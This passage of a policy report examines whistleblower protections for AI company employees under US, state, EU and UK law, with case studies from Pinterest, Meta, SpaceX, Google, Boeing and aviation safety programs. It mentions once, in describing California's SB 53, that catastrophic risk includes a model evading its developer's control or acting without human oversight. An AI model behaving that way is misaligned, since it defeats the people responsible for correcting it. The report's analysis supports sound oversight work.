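Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in any contract that governs an employee's use of confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue the employee, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from them under the federal act. This penalty is mild, and it doesn't help employees who never break the agreement.

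The immunity blocks claims under trade-secret law but does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract, so a company might still sue over the NDA and leave the employee to argue that enforcing it would violate public policy. The employee may also have to establish the immunity in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company manager had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because the record did not yet show whether he qualified for the immunity.

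### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against employees who report violations of law and from adopting policies that prevent such reports.

The rules of proof favor the employee. If the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Since 2024, courts have also presumed retaliation if the company acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, although the company can rebut this.

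In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation. In a joint disclosure, a second or third engineer who confirms a colleague's account therefore has the same protection as the colleague who reported first.

But section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer whose evidence includes a model's training methods would probably need the federal immunity as well. The section also does not protect contractors or anyone who goes to the press.

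### Ifeoma Ozoma and the Silenced No More laws

In June 2020, Ifeoma Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks, who had both worked on public policy at Pinterest, publicly accused the company of racial and gender discrimination. Ozoma had signed an NDA. A 2018 California law limited secrecy in settlements about sex discrimination and sexual harassment but did not cover race, so it protected only part of her account.

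Ozoma then worked with state senator Connie Leyva on the Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022. It bars exit agreements from including non-disparagement terms that would stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The agreement must also state that the employee may discuss harassment, discrimination and other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful, so departing employees learn of this right from the document before they sign it.

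A similar law in Washington State makes an employer liable even for asking an employee to agree to a prohibited term. The employee can recover at least $10,000 without proving a loss of that size.

These laws let people speak to anyone, including a reporter, which most whistleblower statutes don't. Lawmakers could probably allow this because an account of harassment seldom contains a trade secret. The California law focuses on discrimination and harassment. Its wording about other unlawful conduct might cover some safety violations, but it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law. The law also lets companies protect trade secrets that don't involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

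### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first US state law to protect warnings from frontier AI staff specifically. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting either a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk.

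The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press or the public, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) described the law as barring agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

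#### Who and what it covers

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify in January 2026. Other companies have probably qualified since then with newer models.

Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report catastrophic risks under the law. A broad reading might include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. An earlier version also covered contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

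Besides exceeding the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, the harm must come from a single incident, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The model must also cause it in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
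- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that the definition would exclude a cyberattack directed by a person, however large. Engineers would also struggle to estimate whether a new kind of failure could injure 51 people or only 49.

The transparency rules may be more useful because any California employee of the company can report violations under section 1102.5. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

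Suppose a large developer's framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release. If the company skips the test, an engineer can report the broken promise without having to prove that the model could kill anyone. Without that promise, skipping the test might have been legal.

#### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

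Anyone who acts in good faith may use SB 53's reporting channel, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. An engineer with a sincere but weakly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

A court can temporarily block retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the section, and it must consider how the retaliation might frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. A plaintiff who wins can recover legal fees. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government complain that the section doesn't expressly provide compensation for economic loss or emotional distress. LawAI thinks a retaliation suit could still lead to an award of damages.

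Like the SEC's rule, California's SB 53 forbids companies from making contracts that restrict whistleblowing, but the fine gives a large company little reason to comply. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 for each whistleblower violation, compared with $1 million for other SB 53 violations. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $10,000 fine is 0.002% of that.

The state also might not act on a warning about a danger that breaks no law, even if the employee who gave it is fully protected. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks.

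### New York's lower threshold

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers to follow safety and reporting rules but has no whistleblower section like SB 53's. Employees can instead rely on section 740 of the state's labor law, which protects reports of violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers former employees and individual contractors.

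Section 740 can apply when only one person is in danger, which makes it much easier to use than SB 53. But employees have to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, unless an exception such as imminent danger applies. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. It mainly helps people who work in New York, and most frontier AI developers are based in California.

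### Bills before Congress

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, dangers to public safety or national security, or security weaknesses that might let someone steal an AI model. They could report to Congress, regulators, law enforcement, or managers with authority to act.

The bill would stop a company from using an NDA against someone who has made a protected disclosure. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protection comes too late for employees who stay silent because they believe the NDA forbids disclosure. It recommends a ban on impeding disclosures, modeled on the SEC's rule, and fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million per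 violation, nearly three times the SEC's largest penalty under its own rule.

They also object to the wording on dangers, which protects reports that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. An employee might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

Another weakness is that the bill offers double back pay without saying whether that includes lost equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for one year would come to about $557,000, which would cover the engineer's total pay for that year but leave nothing extra as a penalty on the company.

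An employee would normally start with a complaint to the Labor Department, where OSHA handles similar claims. According to GAO, about 4,800 OSHA retaliation cases ended in the employee's favor from 2018 to 2023. Only about 4% of these outcomes were findings that the employer had probably retaliated, and the rest were settlements. An AI engineer might recover some money this way without getting a public ruling that a colleague could rely on.

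#### Where the bills stand

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists it as still in committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December 2026, and neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment appears to have become law.

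A rival plan, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, includes its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but it could also weaken state protections. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override three state laws for frontier developers.

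If SB 53 were among them, section 1102.5 would probably remain in force as a general employment law, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it. The company that skipped its promised test, for example, might no longer be breaking any state rule. A federal standard that covers dangers even when no law is broken would then matter much more.

In July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows the bill waiting in a House committee. CNBC's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* reports that Representative Ted Lieu has sponsored a broader AI bill that protects whistleblowers and does not address overriding state laws.

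All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Both parties have supported whistleblower protection, so the larger uncertainty may be whether it stays tied to a bill that overrides state law.

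### European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. To be protected before that date, a person reporting an AI problem had to connect it to a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, about eight months before full protection began.

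The directive protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the person's report. An employer cannot rely on an NDA if the person reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. EU countries must also penalize employers that hinder reports.

Public disclosure can qualify too. A person may go to the press if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities do not take appropriate action, normally within three months. They may go directly to the press if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

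The directive still covers only breaches of EU law, but the AI Act makes some dangerous practices breaches. Since August 2025 it has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer in Paris might therefore be protected when warning about a practice that would be legal in the United States. It is much less clear that the directive helps an engineer who works in San Francisco under a California contract.

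### Who may tell what to whom

The last two columns show how each law applies to the two cases. "Yes" means that the law gives the employee some protection, but the employee could still lose.

| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom | Lawbreaking told to a regulator | Legal danger told to a journalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | SEC | Yes, for securities law | No |
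| Trade-secret immunity | Employees and contractors | Suspected violations of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Yes, against trade-secret claims | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law | Government, managers, internal investigators | Yes | No |
| California Silenced No More Act | Employees, including departing ones | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone | Yes, for those acts | No |
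| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, SB 53 violations | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Yes, for SB 53 violations | No |
| New York section 740 | Employees and contractors, current or former | Violations, substantial and specific dangers | Managers, public bodies | Yes | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Federal AI violations, dangers, security weaknesses | Government, Congress, managers | Yes, for federal law | No |
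| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Yes | Only if EU law forbids the practice |

Under these US laws, disclosing information to an outside evaluator is no safer for an employee than disclosing it to a journalist, even if the evaluator would keep it secret and understand it better than an official would. If the company has already given the evaluator access to a model, the company's contracts may allow the employee to discuss some information with the evaluator, and the employee should check them first.

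Evaluators who discover a danger themselves have a similar problem. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill would not clearly protect them from the AI company, because they work for a separate organization. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

Whether an engineer is protected when reporting a legal but dangerous practice can depend on whom they tell. A report to a public body might qualify for protection under section 740 in New York, or under SB 53 if the risk is catastrophic. A lawyer can also check whether the practice contradicts the company's published safety framework, because if it does, the engineer could be reporting a violation.

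### Arbitration and Sarah Wynn-Williams

These statutes are harder to use when a contract requires disputes to go to a private arbitrator. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company, in March 2025. Her 2017 severance agreement with the company, now called Meta, contained a non-disparagement clause and required arbitration.

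At Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams on March 12, the day after her book's US publication, to stop promoting it and to prevent further publication as far as she could. The arbitrator based the order on her contract and did not decide whether the book was true. Her publisher had made no such agreement with Meta and kept selling the book, which became a bestseller.

A US judge would have been very reluctant to issue an order like this before a trial, because the Constitution sharply limits court orders that forbid speech in advance. Those limits apply to the government, not to an arbitrator enforcing a private agreement. The speed of the order also helped Meta, because an author's promotion matters most in the weeks after a book appears.

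In April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified before a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China, and Meta disputed her account. That September a British member of Parliament said she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach of her agreement and was close to bankruptcy. She reportedly had not had to pay anything by then.

Wynn-Williams had also filed a complaint with the SEC. Rule 21F-17 protects such complaints, but it does not protect promoting a book. The Silenced No More Act does not cover her agreement because it applies only to agreements signed since 2022.

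The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let employees take retaliation claims to court even if they had agreed in advance to arbitrate. Federal law already gives employees of listed companies this right when they report securities fraud. California would find it harder to offer the same protection because federal arbitration law overrides most state restrictions on arbitration agreements. Under the federal bill, a company could probably still take an employee to arbitration over a newspaper interview, since the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

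### Why employers want confidentiality

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a competitor could hire one employee and obtain research that took years. Companies would have less reason to fund such research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

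These are good arguments against protecting the publication of model weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work, or instructions for misusing a model. They are weaker against protecting confidential reports to an official who can keep a secret. The institute suggests designating a government office with experience handling sensitive information, which would also spare employees from guessing which agency to call. The FTC's experience suggests also barring companies from requiring employees to tell the company about contact with investigators.

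Security can also be a reason to protect whistleblowers. An employee who reports that outsiders could steal a model is defending the company's secrets, and the federal bill specifically protects such a report.

Employers also worry that an employee may damage the company's reputation by misunderstanding a test or raising a speculative fear. Bullock and Arnold expect the federal bill's "substantial and specific" standard to exclude highly speculative harms. That would protect companies from some false alarms, but it may discourage an engineer whose evidence is still incomplete. A confidential report would let an official check the evidence before the public heard the claim.

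Non-disparagement clauses are much harder to justify on these grounds, since they can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. A company that wants to protect its research can list the information that must stay secret and name the officials with whom employees may still share it.

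## Labor law and union agreements

Most whistleblower statutes protect an employee who reports a particular kind of problem to a particular official, whereas US labor law protects employees who act together and can cover a complaint to a journalist. But the complaint has to concern their own working conditions, so the law doesn't cover many warnings about dangerous products. In aviation, employers, unions and the regulator have partly filled that gap by agreeing in advance how to treat people who report safety problems.

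### What section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to join unions and to engage in concerted activity for their "mutual aid or protection". Two employees can use this right without a union. According to *Concerted Activity*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, they may take workplace problems to their employer, a government agency or the media. The employer may not fire them, threaten them or question them coercively for doing so.

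An employee acting alone has the same protection when trying to start group action. This could help someone recruiting colleagues for a joint disclosure.

Employees don't have to follow a formal procedure before acting together. In 1959 seven machinists in Baltimore walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, and their employer fired them. A lower court held that they should first have made a demand and given the company a chance to grant it. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1962, in an opinion reproduced in Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity*.

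### From charge to remedy

An employee has six months from the retaliation to file a charge with one of the Board's regional offices. The office investigates and, if it finds reasonable cause, tries to settle the case. If it can't, it issues a complaint, which is a formal accusation against the employer. An administrative law judge then hears the case, and either side can appeal to the Board and later to a federal appeals court.

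J. J. Keller's *How are unfair labor practice cases processed?* says that about a third of charges have merit and that over 90% of those settle, which leaves about three out of 100 charges for a hearing before a judge.

Filing a charge with the NLRB is free, and the government pays the lawyers who bring the case. According to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*, the Board represents the person who filed the charge once it has issued a complaint. But the employee gives up much of the control over the case. If the Board won't pursue a charge, the employee cannot take the same claim to court. A regional director may also occasionally approve a settlement that the employee refuses to sign, according to the NLRB's *Facilitate Settlements*.

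If the employee wins, the Board can order reinstatement and back pay. In one case described in the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*, staff at an urgent care center wrote an anonymous letter opposing a 10% pay cut. The owner fired two employees who had worked on it, and the Board ordered full back pay and offers of reinstatement.

The Board can't impose fines or punitive damages, and it subtracts what the employee earned elsewhere from back pay. If a company fired an engineer with a cash salary of $280,000 who found an equally paid job three months later, the back pay for lost salary would be $70,000, which would hardly deter a frontier AI company. Lost equity could raise the figure, but the employee would have to prove its value.

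The process has also slowed. Ogletree Deakins' *The Practical NLRB Advisor* (2026) reported that the Board had a record backlog last winter after losing 10% of its staff in a year. It had also spent nearly a year without enough members to decide cases.

### Who and what the Act leaves out

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. Courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. At an AI company, the head of a safety team might have no protection for a complaint that the team's engineers could make safely. The Act probably would not have protected Allan McDonald, who managed the booster project at Morton Thiokol. Independent contractors also have no section 7 rights.

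Labor law protects employees less clearly when they raise concerns about public safety. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the law protects employees who act on matters beyond their own workplace if these affect their interests as employees, but not if the connection is too weak. In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board applied this limit to nurses at Orchard Park, a nursing home in New York State, who had called a state hotline about excessive heat. A majority ruled that the call was unprotected because the nurses were concerned about their patients, not their own working conditions.

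By that reasoning, researchers who warn that a model could help someone build a weapon may have no protection. They would have a better claim if they complained that management made them approve tests without giving them enough time to finish. A demand to change their NDAs would also be closer to a complaint about working conditions. The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to change their agreements and stop retaliating, so it fits section 7 better than a detailed warning would have.

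Employees can also lose protection by attacking the employer's product. In 1949, during a dispute over renewing their union contract, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that criticized the station's programs but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty in 1953.

Workers who publicly criticize their employer's product may lose legal protection even if they mention a labor dispute. Workers at a Jimmy John's franchise in Minnesota, who wanted paid sick leave, put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The franchise fired six of the workers. The Board sided with them, but a federal appeals court reversed that part of its decision in 2017. AI engineers who publicly called their company's model unsafe could face the same objection, even if they were also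 asking for more time to test it.

Section 7 gives employees the right to discuss their pay, workloads and treatment by managers. It does not give them a general right to publish trade secrets, and an employer may punish them for taking confidential test results.

### Severance agreements after McLaren Macomb

In 2020 McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, permanently furloughed 11 employees and offered each a severance agreement that barred them from harming the hospital's image or disclosing its terms. In 2023 the Board ruled that such broad terms make employees forfeit their section 7 rights. Open Casebook's *Protected Concerted Activity* notes that this reversed two Board decisions from the first Trump administration. Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that offering such an agreement to a non-supervisory employee is now a violation, even if the employee never signs.

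The hospital appealed. In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the result without deciding whether the new standard was right. The standard stayed binding on the Board's own judges, according to the law firm Fredrikson.

The Board's general counsel, who chooses which cases to prosecute, has since tried to undo it:

- In February 2025 the acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying the decision. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) points out that this did not change the decision itself, and a Board judge relied on it again in May 2026.
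- On April 7, 2026, the Board applied the standard to Prime Communications, a telecom retailer. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026) reports that the company's non-disparagement terms were meant to be "as broad as possible" and that it also barred departing employees from contacting other employees.
- In August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy to the Board. This gave it the three votes it needs to overturn precedent, according to Phelps Dunbar's *NLRB General Counsel Challenges Biden-Era Employee and Union Rights Decisions* (2026).
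- Days later the general counsel, Crystal Carey, announced that she wanted *McLaren Macomb* overruled. The law firm Benesch identifies the case she is using as *Valley Radiology*.

The Board does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December 2026. Under the current standard, companies can probably still use narrow terms, such as confidentiality limited to trade secrets or a ban on defamatory statements, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*.

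OpenAI's 2024 exit terms closely resembled the hospital's, since they banned disparagement and kept the agreement secret. OpenAI could have pointed to the sentence in its release that preserved labor rights. An employee would then have had to argue that one general sentence did not cure two broad prohibitions. Someone given similar terms today has a good argument under *McLaren Macomb*, but the Board could overrule that precedent before deciding the case.

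### SpaceX: no ruling after nearly four years

In June 2022, SpaceX employees circulated an open letter inside the company that objected to chief executive Elon Musk's "inappropriate, disparaging, sexually charged comments on Twitter" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) and asked SpaceX to distance itself from him. The company fired eight engineers. Some said they were told that the letter was an "extremist act", according to International Employment Lawyer.

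The engineers filed charges in November 2022. The Board's regional office issued a complaint in January 2024, accusing SpaceX of illegally interrogating, surveilling and firing workers. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional because the president could not freely remove its members and judges. In August 2025 a federal appeals court let SpaceX block the case while that lawsuit continued. Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit* notes that appeals courts disagreed about whether federal judges could halt Board cases in this way.

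SpaceX also argued that the labor board had no jurisdiction over it. Airlines and railroads come under the Railway Labor Act and a separate agency, the National Mediation Board, and SpaceX said it belonged with them because it carries people and cargo for hire. The mediation board agreed in January 2026. On February 9 the labor board dismissed the complaint for lack of jurisdiction, according to Labor Relations Update's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026).

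The engineers waited more than three years after filing, and no judge decided whether section 7 protected their letter. The Railway Labor Act protects union organizing, but it less clearly protects an open letter by employees without a union. The engineers also sued SpaceX in a California court in 2024 over alleged harassment and retaliation, and that suit did not depend on the Board.

Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026) describes the dismissal as a signal that the Board will avoid future cases against the company. That could matter to AI researchers because SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026. The Board might treat xAI's staff differently from rocket engineers, but the staff can't be sure it will.

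### Google: a quick concession and slow charges

On November 1, 2018, about 20,000 Google employees around the world walked out to protest the company's handling of sexual misconduct, including a reported $90 million exit package for an executive accused of misconduct in a complaint Google had found credible. Their demands included an end to forced arbitration. A week later, Google ended it for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 it announced it would end it for all employee disputes.

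The timing suggests that the walkout brought about the change after earlier complaints had failed. An employer cannot easily punish 20,000 people for walking out, but the organizers were easier to identify. Claire Stapleton said her managers told her she would be demoted, and Meredith Whittaker said Google told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating, and both women left in 2019.

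That November, Google fired four employees who had been active in workplace protests, accusing them of searching for and sharing documents they did not need for their jobs. Google had hired a consulting firm known for opposing unions. In December it fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice that told colleagues about their labor rights when they visited the firm's website.

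The Board issued a complaint in December 2020 over two of the five dismissals and added the other three in 2021. The hearing began that August, 21 months after the first dismissals. By 2022 Google had settled privately with the workers, so the Board never decided whether Google's data-security explanation was a pretext. The same question would probably arise at an AI company, where employees collecting evidence of a danger may have to open files outside their own projects.

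### Aviation: protection agreed in advance

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a confidential reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

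A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of an incident or hazard. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes the name and returns it to the reporter on a dated slip, which serves as proof of filing. After that, NASA has no name to give a court. A whistleblower escrow, however, usually has to keep some way of identifying or contacting its depositors.

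Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), which began in the 1990s, work inside individual companies. The employer and the FAA sign an agreement, usually with the employees' union. Each party names one member of a review committee, which reads the reports and tries to reach consensus on a response, such as retraining a pilot or rewriting a checklist. If a report suggests a violation and the committee can't agree, the FAA's representative decides how to handle it.

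| | ASRS | ASAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people submit | Incidents, hazards and their own mistakes | Much the same, from employees of one company |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for immunity | Often 24 hours after the shift |
| Who reviews it | NASA analysts | Employer, union and FAA representatives |
| Protection | FAA waives fines and license suspensions for unintentional violations | FAA takes no punitive action on accepted reports, and the employer usually agrees not to use them for discipline |
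| Exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, lack of competence, a recent FAA violation | Crimes, drugs or alcohol, falsification, intentional disregard for safety |

Neither program would necessarily protect someone who leaked a report to the press. ASRS also protects people only from the FAA. It does not stop an airline from firing a pilot for the same mistake, which is one reason pilots' unions wanted ASAPs.

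In Ercole's model of whistleblowing, colleagues refuse to confirm a problem because they fear exposing their own mistakes. Both programs address this fear. For example, a mechanic who forgot a step can report the confusing manual that caused the error without losing a license.

#### Do the programs make flying safer?

ASRS has received more than two million reports and now takes in over 100,000 a year. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. ASAP reports mostly stay with the airline and the FAA, so they are harder to count, but officials have said most describe events the FAA would not otherwise have heard about.

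The volume of reports shows that people trust the programs enough to use them. It is harder to show how many accidents they have prevented. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to a safety group run by the government and the industry. The group used data from voluntary reports, but airlines also installed better collision and terrain warning systems during those years. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was making poor use of ASAP reports to spot national trends.

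A safety reporting agreement protects employees only while the company and the union trust it enough to renew it. In the late 2000s, several airlines, including American and Delta, let their pilots' Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) lapse after the companies and unions disagreed over discipline.

### Boeing: a union without enough protection

Boeing makes aircraft under the same regulator, and many of its engineers belong to a union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA). Two Boeing 737 MAX planes still crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

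The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. They are supposed to put safety first, but Boeing pays and promotes them. In a 2016 company survey, later published by a House committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had evidence before either 737 MAX crash that some of the people checking its aircraft were afraid to report pressure.

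In 2024 SPEEA said Boeing had retaliated against two engineers in this role who insisted in 2022 on rechecking earlier work on the 777 and 787. Both received poor performance reviews. Boeing said it investigated and found no retaliation, but it refused to give SPEEA the report, so the union filed a charge with the labor board to obtain it. An engineer without a union would have had no comparable right to request the report.

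Employees elsewhere in the company had less help. John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, where the production workers had no union. In January 2017 he filed a federal complaint alleging that Boeing had retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. He was still waiting for a hearing when he died in March 2024, during a week of depositions. The police concluded that he had killed himself.

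In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA concluded that Boeing had reduced the likelihood of interference with the engineers who act for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate against these engineers through pay and furlough rankings. Reports to Boeing's internal safety channel rose more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, after a fuselage panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The increase could mean that employees trusted the channel more or that the accident had alarmed them.

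In 2023, Boeing, the engineers' union SPEEA and the FAA agreed to set up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) for Boeing's engineers. The program lets them report safety concerns through a channel that management does not control alone. But an engineer can still lose a promotion for disagreeing with a manager, even if that manager never sees an ASAP report.

### What a union adds

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone for almost any reason that is not illegal. Many union contracts instead require just cause, so the employer has to justify the dismissal. If the two sides can't settle the employee's grievance, a neutral arbitrator can order reinstatement and back pay. The union represents the employee and usually pays its share of the arbitration costs. Employees can also ask for a union representative in any interview that might lead to discipline.

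Arbitration under a union contract helps whistleblowers whose warnings no statute protects, because the arbitrator asks whether the company had a good reason to fire them. Engineers usually still cannot refuse an assignment. Under most contracts, employees have to follow an instruction and file a grievance afterward, and by then the company may have released the product.

In the earlier example, an employee who spoke alone faced an expected cost of $632,500. If just-cause protection halved the chance of retaliation to 25% and the union paid the initial $20,000 in legal fees, the expected cost would fall to about $306,000, which is still more than the $200,000 this employee would accept. For the cost to be acceptable, the chance of retaliation would have to fall to about 16%, or the union would have to negotiate protection for equity as well.

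A union also represents the colleagues whom a warning might embarrass. That kind of conflict apparently ended the engineering society's help in the BART case. A union must by law represent everyone in the workplace fairly, but it can decline to take a weak grievance to arbitration.

### Organizing at AI companies in 2026

Google DeepMind's London office may soon become the first large AI research laboratory with a recognized union. In spring 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". This is consistent with the union's account, because only existing members had voted.

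On May 20 Google refused to voluntarily recognize the unions CWU and Unite but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If such talks fail, unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to order recognition. The two unions had already made such a request for Google's wider UK business (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025).

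Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the union would represent 1,200 employees if more vote yes than no in an upcoming ballot. Organizers hope more than half will take part. If 601 people voted, 301 yes votes could win recognition for everyone, including colleagues afraid to support the union openly.

In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite the Union promises not to give Google the names of people who sign. The unions hold the signatures, somewhat like an escrow agent, and use them to show the committee that a majority wants recognition. Employees can therefore demonstrate their numbers without identifying themselves to management.

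The organizers want employees to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that automates killing. DeepMind argues that they can bargain only over matters like hours and holidays. UK law supports much of that argument, since compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. The petition for Google UK requests bargaining on only those three subjects. Even after winning the ballot, the union might have to use the threat that DeepMind will lose scarce researchers to secure a right to refuse work.

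The campaign has coincided with a dispute over what DeepMind's staff can say. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the union, resigned over the company's military contracts and shared her employment agreement, which barred her from criticizing DeepMind for life. In early November, International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would ease the terms for new hires. By December 1, the company was also considering changes to existing contracts, according to Steinhorn.

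UK law voids any contract term that prevents a protected disclosure, which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger even if nobody has broken the law. Employees have to meet stricter conditions to be protected when they go to the press. The law does not protect ordinary criticism of a company's strategy, but a union could negotiate for that protection.

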